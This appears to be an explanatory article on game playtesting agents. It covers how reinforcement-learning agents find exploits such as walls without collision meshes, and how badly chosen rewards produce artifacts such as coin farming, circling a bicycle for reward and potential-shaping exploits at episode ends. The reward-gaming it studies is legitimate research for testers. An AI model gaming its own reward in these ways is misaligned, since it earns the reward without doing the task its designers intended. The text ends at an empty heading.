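# Game bugs and reward artifacts: how playtesters interpret the exploits their agents find

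## Why would a game tester want an agent to exploit the game?

Playtesting means playing an unfinished game to find its bugs and design flaws before it goes on sale. Studios have always used people for this, and for some years they have also used programs, called playtesting agents. Some agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, while others run on a language model that looks at the screen and decides which button to press. An agent can win in a way the studio didn't plan, for instance by walking through a wall that should be solid. Such an unintended advantage is called an exploit, and testers are often glad to see one. But an agent can also appear to cheat because of a mistake in the test itself.

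Testers mostly look for mundane faults. In their 2021 talk *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslen and Tollmar listed players who get stuck, walk through walls, or fall through the ground; maps and characters that unbalance the game; and graphical errors such as missing textures.

### The size of the job

*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Battlefield V*, a large multiplayer shooter from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), required tests of 601 features. Testing them by hand would take around 0.5 million hours, or about 300 work-years, which is more than 800 hours per feature. Gisslen and Tollmar quoted a colleague's estimate that playing every map in every mode of the same game for an hour takes 2,304 hours of testers' time, a full working day for 288 people.

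Both estimates come from EA staff who were arguing for automation and did not show how they calculated the figures. Still, the reason for their size is clear enough. Teams retest a feature each time the game changes around it and, as SEED, EA's applied research group, pointed out in 2023, they also test features that the studio later scraps.

The older form of automation is the scripted bot. EA's system, AutoPlayers, lets a tester give a bot objectives such as "move", "defend" or "attack", and lower-level code works out the details. Such bots typically follow a navigation mesh, a map prepared in advance of the surfaces where the developers expect characters to walk. This makes them predictable, which testers like, but it also keeps them away from places where nobody expects a player to go. Scripts also break when the game changes. During the development of *Battlefield 2042*, the helicopters'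 flight settings kept changing, even expert human players found them very hard to steer, and the team had no time to rewrite the control script properly after every change. Gillberg and colleagues therefore trained an agent to fly the helicopters, because they could retrain it on new settings without writing new flying instructions.

Learning agents also play fast. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) ran theirs on five machines at about 30,000 game actions per second. If a person manages ten actions per second, that equals 3,000 human players. This compares only the rate of button presses, not judgement, and the agents played in small, purpose-built test levels. Full games are slower to work with. Gillberg and colleagues could run 250 agents at once in *Battlefield 2042*, but only 7 in *Dead Space*, a single-player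 horror game.

People still do much of the testing even as automation grows, according to studies of industry practice cited in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Companies want to shift the balance. The Japanese publisher Square Enix aims to automate 70% of its quality-assurance and debugging tasks by the end of 2027, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. *Roblox shows off Playtest Agent for Roblox devs to test games* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that Roblox, a platform where users build and publish their own games, has announced a testing agent that supports multiplayer games.

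### One short episode

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the standard vocabulary, which can be introduced with a few seconds of play in an imaginary game.

A character stands four paces from a flag, with a fence in between. A footbridge starts two paces behind the character, crosses over the fence and ends at the flag. The player wins by touching the flag before the clock runs out.

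The agent is the learner that controls the character, and the environment is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives the current state (here, the positions of the character and the flag) and picks an action, such as a step forward, a step back or a jump. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the tester gives +1 for every pace nearer to the flag and −1 for every pace farther away. Bergdahl and colleagues similarly rewarded the agent for approaching a goal and penalized it equally for retreating. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the character touches the flag or time runs out.

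The transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In a video game, this function is the rules as the programmers actually coded them, including the physics, the behaviour of computer opponents and the shape of every obstacle. Suppose the designers wanted a fence to be too high to jump, so that a jump lands on the far side with probability 0. If somebody then sets the jump slightly too strong, the probability becomes 1, and in mathematical terms that change is the whole bug.

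A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Training typically starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, and adjusts it towards actions that lead to a higher return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the footbridge collects two rewards of −1 and then six of +1, while one that goes over the fence collects four of +1, if the jump counts as one pace. Without discounting (γ = 1), both routes have a return of 4. With γ = 0.9, the footbridge is worth about 1.90 and the fence about 3.44. An agent that has tried the jump often enough will therefore tend to settle on it, since the calculation does not distinguish cheating from legitimate play.

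### What the agent optimises and what the designers wanted

The example contains four things that are easy to run together:

- The game as built is the program that runs, with a fence that a character can jump.
- The game as its designers intended it has a fence that nobody can jump. This version exists in design documents and in people's heads.
- The game's own win condition is to touch the flag in time. Other games keep a score instead.
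- The tester's reward is the +1 or −1 per pace, which the tester wrote in order to train the agent and which no player ever sees.

The agent's training uses only the game as built and the tester's reward, and the formalism doesn't represent what the designers intended. A game defect is a fault in the game under test. The fence is a game defect because the program departs from the designers' plan. A reward artifact is a different kind of failure, in which the agent's behaviour earns the tester's reward but gains nothing under the game's own score or win condition.

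In real tests the tester's reward can sit a long way from anything that players care about. For the helicopters in *Battlefield 2042*, Gillberg and colleagues set the agent to fly through a chain of points in the air and land at the last one. At each step its reward was

α/d + βφ + κδ + ψ·(1 on arrival, otherwise 0),

where d is the distance from the straight line between the previous point and the next, φ measures how squarely the helicopter faces the next point, δ is the distance gained towards it since the last step, and the remaining Greek letters are weights that the testers can adjust. They added a penalty for flying sideways or upside down. All of this is sensible for teaching a program to fly, but a *Battlefield* player does not win a match by keeping close to an invisible line.

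In other tests the two overlap. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They rewarded every goal, which the game also counts. To make learning easier, they added smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of going in. These smaller rewards exist only in the test.

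### Exploits, logical bugs and the use of ignorance

Bergdahl and colleagues distinguish exploits from logical bugs. They define an exploit as a bug that gives the player an "unfair advantage", such as walking through walls or hiding inside objects where other players cannot see you. Both happen when an object lacks its collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes it solid. A logical bug has unpredictable, unintended effects on play. The standard example is a spot on the map where the player gets stuck, and the worst logical bugs make the game unplayable.

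If an exploit raises the agent's return, training pushes the agent towards it, and a tester can see it in the finished agent's play. A spot where the character gets stuck lowers the return, so training pushes the agent away from it. A tester who watches only the finished agent may never see that spot, and finding it requires checking where earlier episodes ended.

The definition is a little narrow because it makes every exploit a bug. In the hockey game, the agents were looking for weaknesses in the goalkeeper's behavior, and a goalkeeper can have a weak side even when the code works correctly. Whether such a weakness is a defect depends on what the designers will accept. The broader sense of "exploit", any advantage that the designers did not intend, covers both bugs and weaknesses of this kind.

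Bergdahl and colleagues argue that an agent's ignorance of how a game is meant to be played is useful in testing, though they concede it could look like a disadvantage. A human tester knows roughly how designers want people to play, and may not bother to walk into every wall to see whether it is solid. An agent that starts from nothing has no such expectations. Their experiment supports this on a small scale. The agent learned to go through a wall that had no collision mesh, while a scripted bot kept to its navigation mesh and missed the shortcut.

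The same paper also recommends these agents because they behave more like human players than scripts do. They can do so and still lack a tester's expectations if they move as freely as a player but don't share a player's idea of what a wall is for. The argument that this ignorance helps agents find exploits suits those that learn a game from scratch. It may apply less to a language model, which has presumably absorbed a good deal of writing about how people normally play games and so probably shares some of the tester's expectations. Ignorance also isn't necessary for finding exploits. Human playtesters had already found some in the hockey goalkeeper by hand, over hours of play, and the agents saved them labour.

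An agent's ignorance of how the game is meant to work also has drawbacks. An agent trained to maximise a score will find only the oddities that raise it. As Luo and colleagues note, it may repeat one safe route and never try optional parts of the game or recover from a failure. It also cannot report that a wall it passed through was supposed to be solid. A person or a separate check, which testers call a test oracle, has to determine whether the game behaved correctly.

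### The same behaviour as failure and as result

An exploit usually spoils the experiment for a researcher who wants a skilled player. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They advise rewarding only the win, so that an agent that maximises its reward also does what its designer wanted. On this view, a researcher whose agent collects reward in an unwanted way should correct the reward or repair the environment, then train again.

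An agent that exploits the game can be useful to a tester because finding exploits is part of the tester's job. When Fuchs and colleagues showed their agents' scoring strategies to the *NHL 26* development team, six of them matched exploits that human testers had already found. The build was an old one that still contained those exploits, so the matches were evidence that the method worked. Studios would rather have an agent find an exploit before release than have players find it afterwards. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers EA's football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, describes the harm that follows when players discover a weakness in the goalkeeper and use it systematically to score.

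Because their purposes differ, a researcher keeps the trained policy, while a tester may have more use for the data from training. Gisslen and Tollmar rewarded their exploring agents for reaching new places. They said the final model might well be useless, but the data from its training could be very useful because it records where the agents went.

Still, testers do not welcome every surprise. The chess program in Sutton and Barto's example, which captures pieces but loses the game, would disappoint them too, because it exposes a badly chosen reward rather than a fault in chess that someone could fix. Testers have good reason to want exploits of the game but very little reason to want exploits of the test, though both can produce a rising reward curve and a strange video.

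The character that jumps the fence may do so because the game makes its jump too strong, in which case players will find the exploit too. Or the agent may land on top of the fence and stay there until time runs out, because it has collected reward for getting close to the flag and would lose some by climbing down to look for another way. The agent never touches the flag, so this is a reward artifact, even if the fence also needs fixing. The cause may also lie in the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the agent and the game and records the results. If the harness runs the game faster than normal, the physics may miss a collision that it would catch at normal speed, and no player could repeat the jump.

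The agent's training cannot separate these cases, because it treats everything outside the agent as the environment. The game, the tester's reward and the harness all reach the agent as one stream of states and numbers. A person watching the result can't do much better without further tests. When Gillberg and colleagues tried to speed up training by running *Battlefield 2042* faster than normal, the parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of the session, which on video would look just like a hole in the map.

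## How does a reward-seeking agent find holes in a level?

A learning agent usually finds a hole in a level by accident and then keeps using it because it earns more reward. Early in training the policy is close to random, and eventually one run passes through a fault and reaches the goal faster than usual. Because that run's return is higher than what the agent had been getting, the learning algorithm makes the actions behind it slightly more likely. The next batch of runs therefore goes through the fault more often, which makes those actions more likely again, until almost every run goes that way.

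An agent can find a hole through a very unlikely accident if it plays enough. Suppose a wandering agent has a one in 10,000 chance per episode of slipping through a particular gap. After 50,000 episodes, its chance of having done so at least once is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%. The agent may not learn the exploit from one success, though, because a single success changes the policy only a little and later updates can undo the change. A fault that takes a long, precise sequence of moves to reach can therefore stay hidden for a very long time.

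### The wall without a collision mesh

Bergdahl and colleagues tested this idea in four small levels. In *Exploit*, one wall has no collision mesh. *Stuck Player* is similar but has five areas that trap any character who enters them. *Navigation* requires jumping and climbing, and a climbable wall is the only way to the two farthest goals. *Dynamic Navigation* is the same level with four moving platforms. The agents always started from the same positions, so they had to travel to reach the rest of the map.

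At each step the agent received 27 numbers. These included its position relative to the goal and distance from it, its velocity and rotation, whether it was climbing or touching the ground, how soon it could jump again and how much time remained. The last 12 came from ray casts, which are straight lines that the game projects from the character to detect nearby objects. Ray casts in game engines usually register the same collision shapes that make objects solid. The paper doesn't specify whether these did, but if they did, the agent would have detected an open gap where a person would have seen the faulty wall.

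The agent used the equivalent of a game controller to move forward and back, turn, sidestep and jump. Its reward at each step was proportional to d_{t−1} − d_t, where d_t is the distance to the goal at step t. Over a run, these differences add up to d_0 − d_T, the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the route. As with the footbridge and the fence, a shortcut earns more reward only because later rewards count for less and because a slower agent may run out of time.

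Bergdahl and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which had tended to reach higher scores than the other algorithms they tried. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits how much the policy can gain from changing in a single update. In the settings their slides give for a larger map, the policy gains nothing more once an action is 20% more likely than it was before the update. A habit such as walking through a wall therefore builds up over many updates.

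Training took between 50 million and 1,000 million frames, depending on the level. At the team's rate of 30,000 actions per second, that is about half an hour to nine hours, counting one action per frame. Heat maps of the *Exploit* level show that the agents had spread evenly over the map after 5 million steps, and that by the end of training they were taking a nearly optimal path through the faulty wall. They reached 80% of the maximum reward after 88 million frames in *Exploit*, compared with 299 million in *Navigation* and 342 million in *Dynamic Navigation*. One goal in *Dynamic Navigation* required jumps along two thin ledges, and the agents reached it only towards the end.

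In *Stuck Player*, trained agents learn to avoid the traps. Bergdahl and colleagues found the traps by plotting where the agents were when each episode ended. The time-outs clustered clearly enough in all five trap areas to identify them by eye.

These results show that the mechanism works, but the researchers had planted all of these faults in a small test level. A studio can't infer from the experiment how many unknown faults the same agents would find in a full game.

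The reward also limits where the agents look, because it draws them towards the goal. They test whatever stands in the way thoroughly and may barely touch a wall at the other end of the map. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, argue that Bergdahl and colleagues' rewards for reaching chosen goals discourage exploration elsewhere. Agents can also miss holes because, once they have found the best shortcut, finding a worse one earns no extra reward. When Fuchs and colleagues repeated ordinary training 20 times in their hockey game, every run settled on one of the same two shots.

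### Why a scripted bot stays on the path

A bot that follows a navigation mesh would not have found the shortcut however long it ran. Lu and colleagues describe such a mesh as a collection of flat convex polygons, each marking an area where a character can move without hitting an obstacle. The links between neighbouring polygons form a graph, and a standard search algorithm such as A* finds a path through it. If the mesh treats a wall as an obstacle, no link crosses it, so the bot never touches the wall and can't discover that it isn't solid. The mesh also rarely covers the places where players get stuck, so the bot is unlikely to find those either.

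The mesh is still useful for comparison. Lu and colleagues checked it against the places their own exploring agents reached. They flagged any point more than three metres from the mesh as a possible bug, and also noted parts of the mesh that no agent had reached, where something might be blocking the way. They had planted a badly configured wall on their smallest map, and the flagged points showed where agents had climbed onto it and fallen off the map. A point far from the mesh isn't always a fault, because a player may be allowed to jump somewhere the mesh leaves out.

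### Rewarding new places

If a goal narrows the search, the tester can remove the goal. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents only for going where few agents had been. The system keeps a list of visited points. If an agent is more than five metres from every point on the list, its position becomes a new entry with a count of 1. Otherwise the system adds 1 to N_i, the count for the nearest point i. The reward is

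R_t = 0.5 × (1 − N_i/500),

so a new place pays about 0.5, the 250th visit pays 0.25 and the 500th pays nothing. Once a place stops paying, training pushes the agents towards somewhere else.

The researchers ran 320 agents on a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and long series of jumps. Each episode lasted a minute of game time. New episodes started from places agents had already reached, with a preference for those with few visits, so the agents didn't need to repeat the whole journey. In about 24 hours they covered around 90% of the map, measured against an estimated maximum of 25,000 points. Agents that acted at random, with starting places chosen the same way, reached only the easy areas.

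As with Gisslen and Tollmar's exploring agents, the useful output is the record of where the agents went. The designer can draw a boundary around the playable area, and the system saves the path of any agent that crosses it at a new spot. Crossing the boundary also ends the episode, since otherwise an agent that fell out of the level could presumably keep collecting reward for every five metres of empty space. The system also counts how often episodes end at each point, and an unusually high count is a sign that players get stuck there.

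Gordillo and colleagues had planted faults in this map too. The records revealed a wall segment with no collision box and every one of the surfaces that they had made to freeze a character in place. More interestingly, the records also led them to faults that they had not planted:

- Agents got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the level.
- The slope of the walls at one corner let agents climb to a platform that they should have reached only by elevator.
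- Agents fell into a gap between two platforms and could not get out.

These are better evidence than the planted faults, because nobody knew in advance what the agents should find. However, the researchers built the map for the experiment, and the paper does not report how many faults the agents missed.

A reward for new positions is good at finding ways out of the map and into closed areas. It is worse at finding faults that connect two places agents have already visited often. If agents have visited two rooms hundreds of times and the wall between them isn't solid, walking through it earns no reward, and the map of visited points looks the same as before. Gordillo and colleagues partly dealt with this by also recording which points agents had moved between directly. They found the corner that bypassed the elevator by drawing a path from those connections.

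Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) note in *CA2* that different actions in the same game state can run different parts of the program's code. An agent could therefore visit every position in a level without triggering the function that contains a bug. Their agent instead tries to make the game run a chosen function, and it receives a list of the functions currently running along with the usual observations.

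### Does the explorer need to learn?

Lu and colleagues adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising positions and returns to them. Their version saves any position more than a metre from those already found. Every 128 steps, it moves each agent to a saved position, favouring those with few visits or those close to an unreached part of the navigation mesh. The agent then acts at random from there. With 16 agents on one machine, this method covered the navigation mesh of a 1.5 km by 1.5 km map within 10 hours.

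Lu and colleagues compared it with random network distillation (RND), a common way to reward curiosity without counting visits. RND trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones recur, so it can be used as a novelty reward. RND did much worse on the large maps. Even when the RND agents could restart from the same promising positions, they explored faster at first but then fell behind agents that acted at random.

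This seems to contradict Gordillo and colleagues, whose random agents failed at the difficult jumps. The two teams used different maps, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the restarts probably explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues saved positions every metre rather than every five, and restarted far more often. That breaks a long series of jumps into short pieces, and a random agent needs to get only one piece right at a time. The method requires a game that can save and restore its state on demand, which may be possible in a test build but not in a finished game.

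### Exploring near a human's route

Good coverage still leaves someone to sort through a huge number of recorded paths. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, tried to reduce that work by showing the agents how people are supposed to reach a place, then looking for other ways to get there. CCPT stands for Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories. For each of four hard-to-reach areas, the researchers supplied six demonstrations of the intended route. The reward was

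R = α·r_c + (1 − α)·r_i + r_e.

Here r_c is a curiosity reward from RND. The imitation reward, r_i, comes from a network trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's own play, and it is highest when the network classifies the agent's play as a demonstration. The last term, r_e, is 10 for every step the agent spends in the goal area. An agent that arrives sooner can spend more steps there and get more reward, so training can reinforce a shortcut.

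The weight α varies at random between 0 and 1 from one episode to the next, and the agent receives its value as an observation. The agent learns to copy the demonstrations when α is near 0 and to explore when it is near 1. Because copying keeps bringing agents back to the intended route, the RND network learns to predict that route well, and its error stays lower there than elsewhere. After training, the system takes the runs with α of at least 0.5 that reached the goal, averages r_c along each one, and highlights those whose average is above a threshold, since they took an unfamiliar path.

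Sestini and colleagues illustrate four of the faults that it highlighted:

- A tiny section of wall had no collision box, and the agent used it together with the slight slope of a pillar to get into the goal area.
- An object stood too close to a wall, and the agent used it to jump over and skip the main entrance.
- A climbable surface allowed the agent to get over a wall with precisely timed double jumps.
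- A glitch let the agent jump again and again in mid-air, so it could clear the wall without any support.

The researchers say the agent had learned to use the infinite jump rather than stumbling on it at random. A tester can use a policy that repeats a glitch to work out how to reproduce it.

They also compared CCPT with three variants of the same model. The first kept α fixed at 0.5. The second combined the reward for reaching the goal with imitation only, and the third combined it with curiosity only.

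| Method | States visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed mixture | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

CCPT visited 20% fewer states than curiosity alone, despite the abstract's claim of better coverage than the baselines. It still found three more bugs, which suggests that, at least on this map, where the agents explored mattered more than how much they explored. CCPT's bigger advantage was in highlighting, where it picked out all 13 of the bugs it found, while curiosity alone picked out only 3 of its 10.

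The curiosity baseline in the table is CCPT's own model with α fixed at 1, not a rerun of Gordillo and colleagues' agents, so the table doesn't show that CCPT beats their method. The comparison also omits the total number of bugs in the map and the number of harmless routes the system highlighted by mistake. The second number matters because a filter that flagged nearly everything would score well on the last column.

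The researchers also ran CCPT on a level in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter *Doom*, with the enemies and props removed. One of the routes it highlighted skipped part of the level through a tiny gap between two walls.

CCPT can miss faults too far from the demonstrations, as Sestini and colleagues acknowledge, and it needs a separate experiment for each area. Its filter keeps only runs that reach the goal, so it won't highlight a spot where the character gets stuck. If the demonstrator happens to use a fault, the system will treat it as part of the intended route.

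### Newer explorers

These methods date from 2021 and 2022, and later researchers have changed how agents explore, partly because a broken level can spoil training. In preliminary tests for *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, Celemin (2025) observed that a fault lasting a single frame could harm the whole learning process. He therefore used agents already trained to move in controlled levels, and a separate search program sent them to the least explored parts of the map. In unfamiliar areas, the agents took more random actions so that they would make mistakes such as running into objects.

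Celemin tested this with a "ghost wall" that looked solid but wasn't. Over 20 one-hour runs, the full system achieved 2.52 times the coverage of agents sent to random destinations without extra random actions. Removing the random actions from the full system lowered that ratio only to 2.43, but the agents then passed through the ghost wall far fewer times. Agents with similar coverage can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to run into a fault.

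High coverage is still hard to achieve in some games. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, paired an agent that acts with a second agent that only observes and shares what it sees. The pair generally covered more than a single agent, but their coverage peaked at around 55% on the largest levels of a maze game. The study did not count bugs.

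Reports of unplanned bugs in commercial games are more persuasive, though the numbers are small. Luo and colleagues cite Wuji, a 2019 system that combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search and found three new bugs that developers confirmed. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, 2025) reports that TITAN, which uses a language model to test online role-playing games, found four previously unknown bugs. TITAN is in use in eight quality-assurance pipelines.

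Recent systems also tend to separate exploration from judgement. In *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) switched off the collision shapes of random objects in a level and sent an agent to explore it. They then asked six models that interpret images to pick out the frames in which solid objects overlapped. All six raised many false alarms, often because the character was standing close to a wall.

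## When does the tester's own reward produce the exploit?

A trained agent learns to go through a hole in a level only if doing so earns more reward than the intended route, and that depends on the reward values the tester chose. Small changes to those values can lead the agent to ignore the hole, so the tester may miss it, or can make some other behaviour earn more than reaching the goal. The made-up level below shows how.

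### One level, four ways to play it

A character starts 8 metres from a goal, on the other side of a wall that lacks a collision mesh. The intended route leads away from the goal at first, goes round the end of the wall and is 20 metres long. The character moves at 2 metres per second, and an episode lasts at most 120 seconds. The agent's reward has four parts:

- It earns 1 for every metre nearer to the goal, in a straight line, and loses 1 for every metre farther away.
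- It earns 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.
- It loses 0.5 for every second that passes.
- It earns 5 for each coin it picks up at the starting point. A coin appears there every 5 seconds, the first one 5 seconds into the episode.

Without discounting, four ways of playing give these returns:

| Behaviour | Distance | Goal | Time | Coins | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the wall | 8 | 10 | −5 | 0 | 13 |
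| Walk through the wall | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 16 |
| Collect coins for the whole episode | 0 | 0 | −60 | 120 | 60 |
| Collect coins until the last 4 seconds, then walk through the wall | 8 | 10 | −60 | 115 | 73 |

Every run that reaches the goal earns 8 for distance, whatever its route, so the two routes differ only in their time penalty. Walking round the wall takes 10 seconds and going through the hole takes 4, so going through the hole adds 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the reward.

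If the tester removes the coins and the time penalty, both routes give a return of 18. The hole in the wall is still there, but the agent has no reason to prefer it to the long way round. Early in training, the agent might still stumble through the hole, since the distance reward pulls it in that direction. If the tester then watched it take the intended route, they would learn nothing about the hole. In this level, the time penalty exposes the fault, even though it looks like a minor training aid.

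The coins cause the opposite problem. Standing still and collecting them earns almost four times as much reward as going through the wall. The best policy in the table still uses the hole, because walking round would mean leaving 6 seconds earlier and missing a coin, which would reduce the return to 68. But the agent goes through the wall only in the last 4 seconds of a two-minute recording. It can time its departure only if its observations include the clock, as those of Bergdahl and colleagues' agents did; otherwise it may never leave the coins.

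Discounting can change the result again, even if the level and the reward stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, collecting coins for the whole episode is worth about 33.6, compared with 15.6 for going straight through the wall. With a factor of 0.9 per second, the coins are worth about 3.0 and the wall about 12.5, so the agent should ignore the coins. A tester who thinks of the discount factor as a technical setting of the learning algorithm could easily overlook its effect on the agent's behavior.

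### Who put the coin there?

If the testers added the coin reward to teach the agent to pick things up, collecting coins for two minutes is a reward artifact. No player will ever receive those points, and the remedy is to change the reward and train again. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. An agent may be rewarded for collecting items along a path so that it follows the path, but if the items reappear, it can keep collecting them without getting anywhere.

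If the coins instead belong to the game and the 5 points are part of its own score, the agent behaves identically and the video looks the same, but a player could also climb the scoreboard by standing still. That may be a scoring defect, depending on what the score is for, since some games deliberately let patient players earn points slowly. In both versions, the missing collision is a game defect, and the coins make it harder to notice.

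### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The distance reward and the tester's coins are both shaping rewards, meaning extra reward for intermediate progress. The distance reward did no harm in the example, but the coins ruined the test. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) explains the difference between the two kinds.

Their method starts by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

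F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a better state earns something, and moving back costs something. The useful property appears when the shaping rewards of a whole episode are discounted and added up. For three steps, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on for an episode of any length. This is called telescoping. After N steps the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the states in between. The agent can't choose where it starts, so if the term for the final state vanishes too, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy, and the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, the final term does vanish as long as the potential stays within fixed bounds, because γᴺ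 shrinks towards zero.

The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other form of reward added to moves between states may make a worse policy optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) seminar slides about the paper, adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

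The distance reward in the example fits this form. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, Φ(s) = −d, then without discounting F is d − d′, the number of metres gained. Bergdahl and colleagues built their distance reward the same way.

With discounting, a plain difference in distance no longer matches the shaping formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which multiplies the new potential by γ. In the first section's example, the tester used a plain reward per pace, and discounting made the illegal jump over the fence worth more than the footbridge. With the formula, both routes would have been worth exactly 4, and the agent would not have had the preference that exposed the jump. A tester who wants the agent to reveal shortcuts therefore has to encourage them through the rest of the reward, for instance with a time penalty or a discounted reward for winning.

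The formula also explains a famous mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

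Klassen reduces this to a short row of states. Every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back gain 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this long enough scores higher than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 for every backward step turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 2. The example level would have had the same problem if its tester had forgotten to penalise moving away from the goal. In 120 seconds, an agent that paced back and forth would cover 240 metres, half of them towards the goal, and its return would be 120 − 60 = 60, the same as it could earn from the coins.

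### Where the guarantee runs out

A tester cannot conclude that strange behaviour must come from the game just because the shaping reward is potential-based, since that argument has several gaps.

Potential-based shaping can produce an exploit at the end of an episode, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has no reward but a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above about 0.1, it prefers the ending with no reward, even though the shaping reward follows the formula exactly.

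The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. Grześ also applies this to episodes that end at a time limit, because they too have a final state. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

A tester could turn the coins into a potential by letting Φ be 5 times the number of coins collected so far. Without discounting, the agent still gets 5 for each coin it picks up, but if the potential drops to zero at the end, the last step of a full episode subtracts all 120. Collecting coins then returns −60, and going straight through the wall is the best policy again, with a return of 16. If the tester forgets to reset the potential at the time limit, the agent keeps the 120 and the artifact comes back.

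Resetting the final potentials also has a drawback. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), if the goal is the only source of reward, every run that misses it ends up with the same return, however close it came. The method in that paper leaves the final potentials alone, which speeds up learning but may change the best policy. A tester may reasonably make the same choice, but the theorem then no longer applies.

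The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, and a tester watches whatever policy the agent had when the training budget ran out, which may not be optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of what its actions are worth. Shaping therefore changes what the agent tries first, and the effect wears off only as experience corrects those estimates. This result holds for simple learners that store their estimates in a table. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, cautions against assuming that it carries over to neural networks.

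Even a perfect potential can leave an agent poorly trained. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) had an agent cross a 25-by-25 grid. The potential of each square was its true value, meaning the best return obtainable from there, so a correct move earned a shaped reward of exactly zero and a wrong one earned less. Yet agents whose initial estimates were all −1 or all 1 had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started from 0 did much better but took a long time to settle, and starting from 0.01 removed that delay.

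In the version of the example where the last step takes back the coin rewards, a half-trained agent might well spend its time collecting coins. It receives 5 for each coin immediately, but needs many full episodes to learn that the last step cancels those rewards. The character that stayed on top of the fence in the first section could be a similar case.

The theorem also covers only the difference between training with and without the shaping term. The tester may have invented the rest of the reward. In the example, no player receives 10 points at the goal or loses 0.5 per second. If that part of the reward is badly chosen, potential-based shaping will not fix it. A tester can conclude only that, if episode ends are handled correctly, the shaping term did not change which policy is best.

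### A test agent that kept stopping a robot

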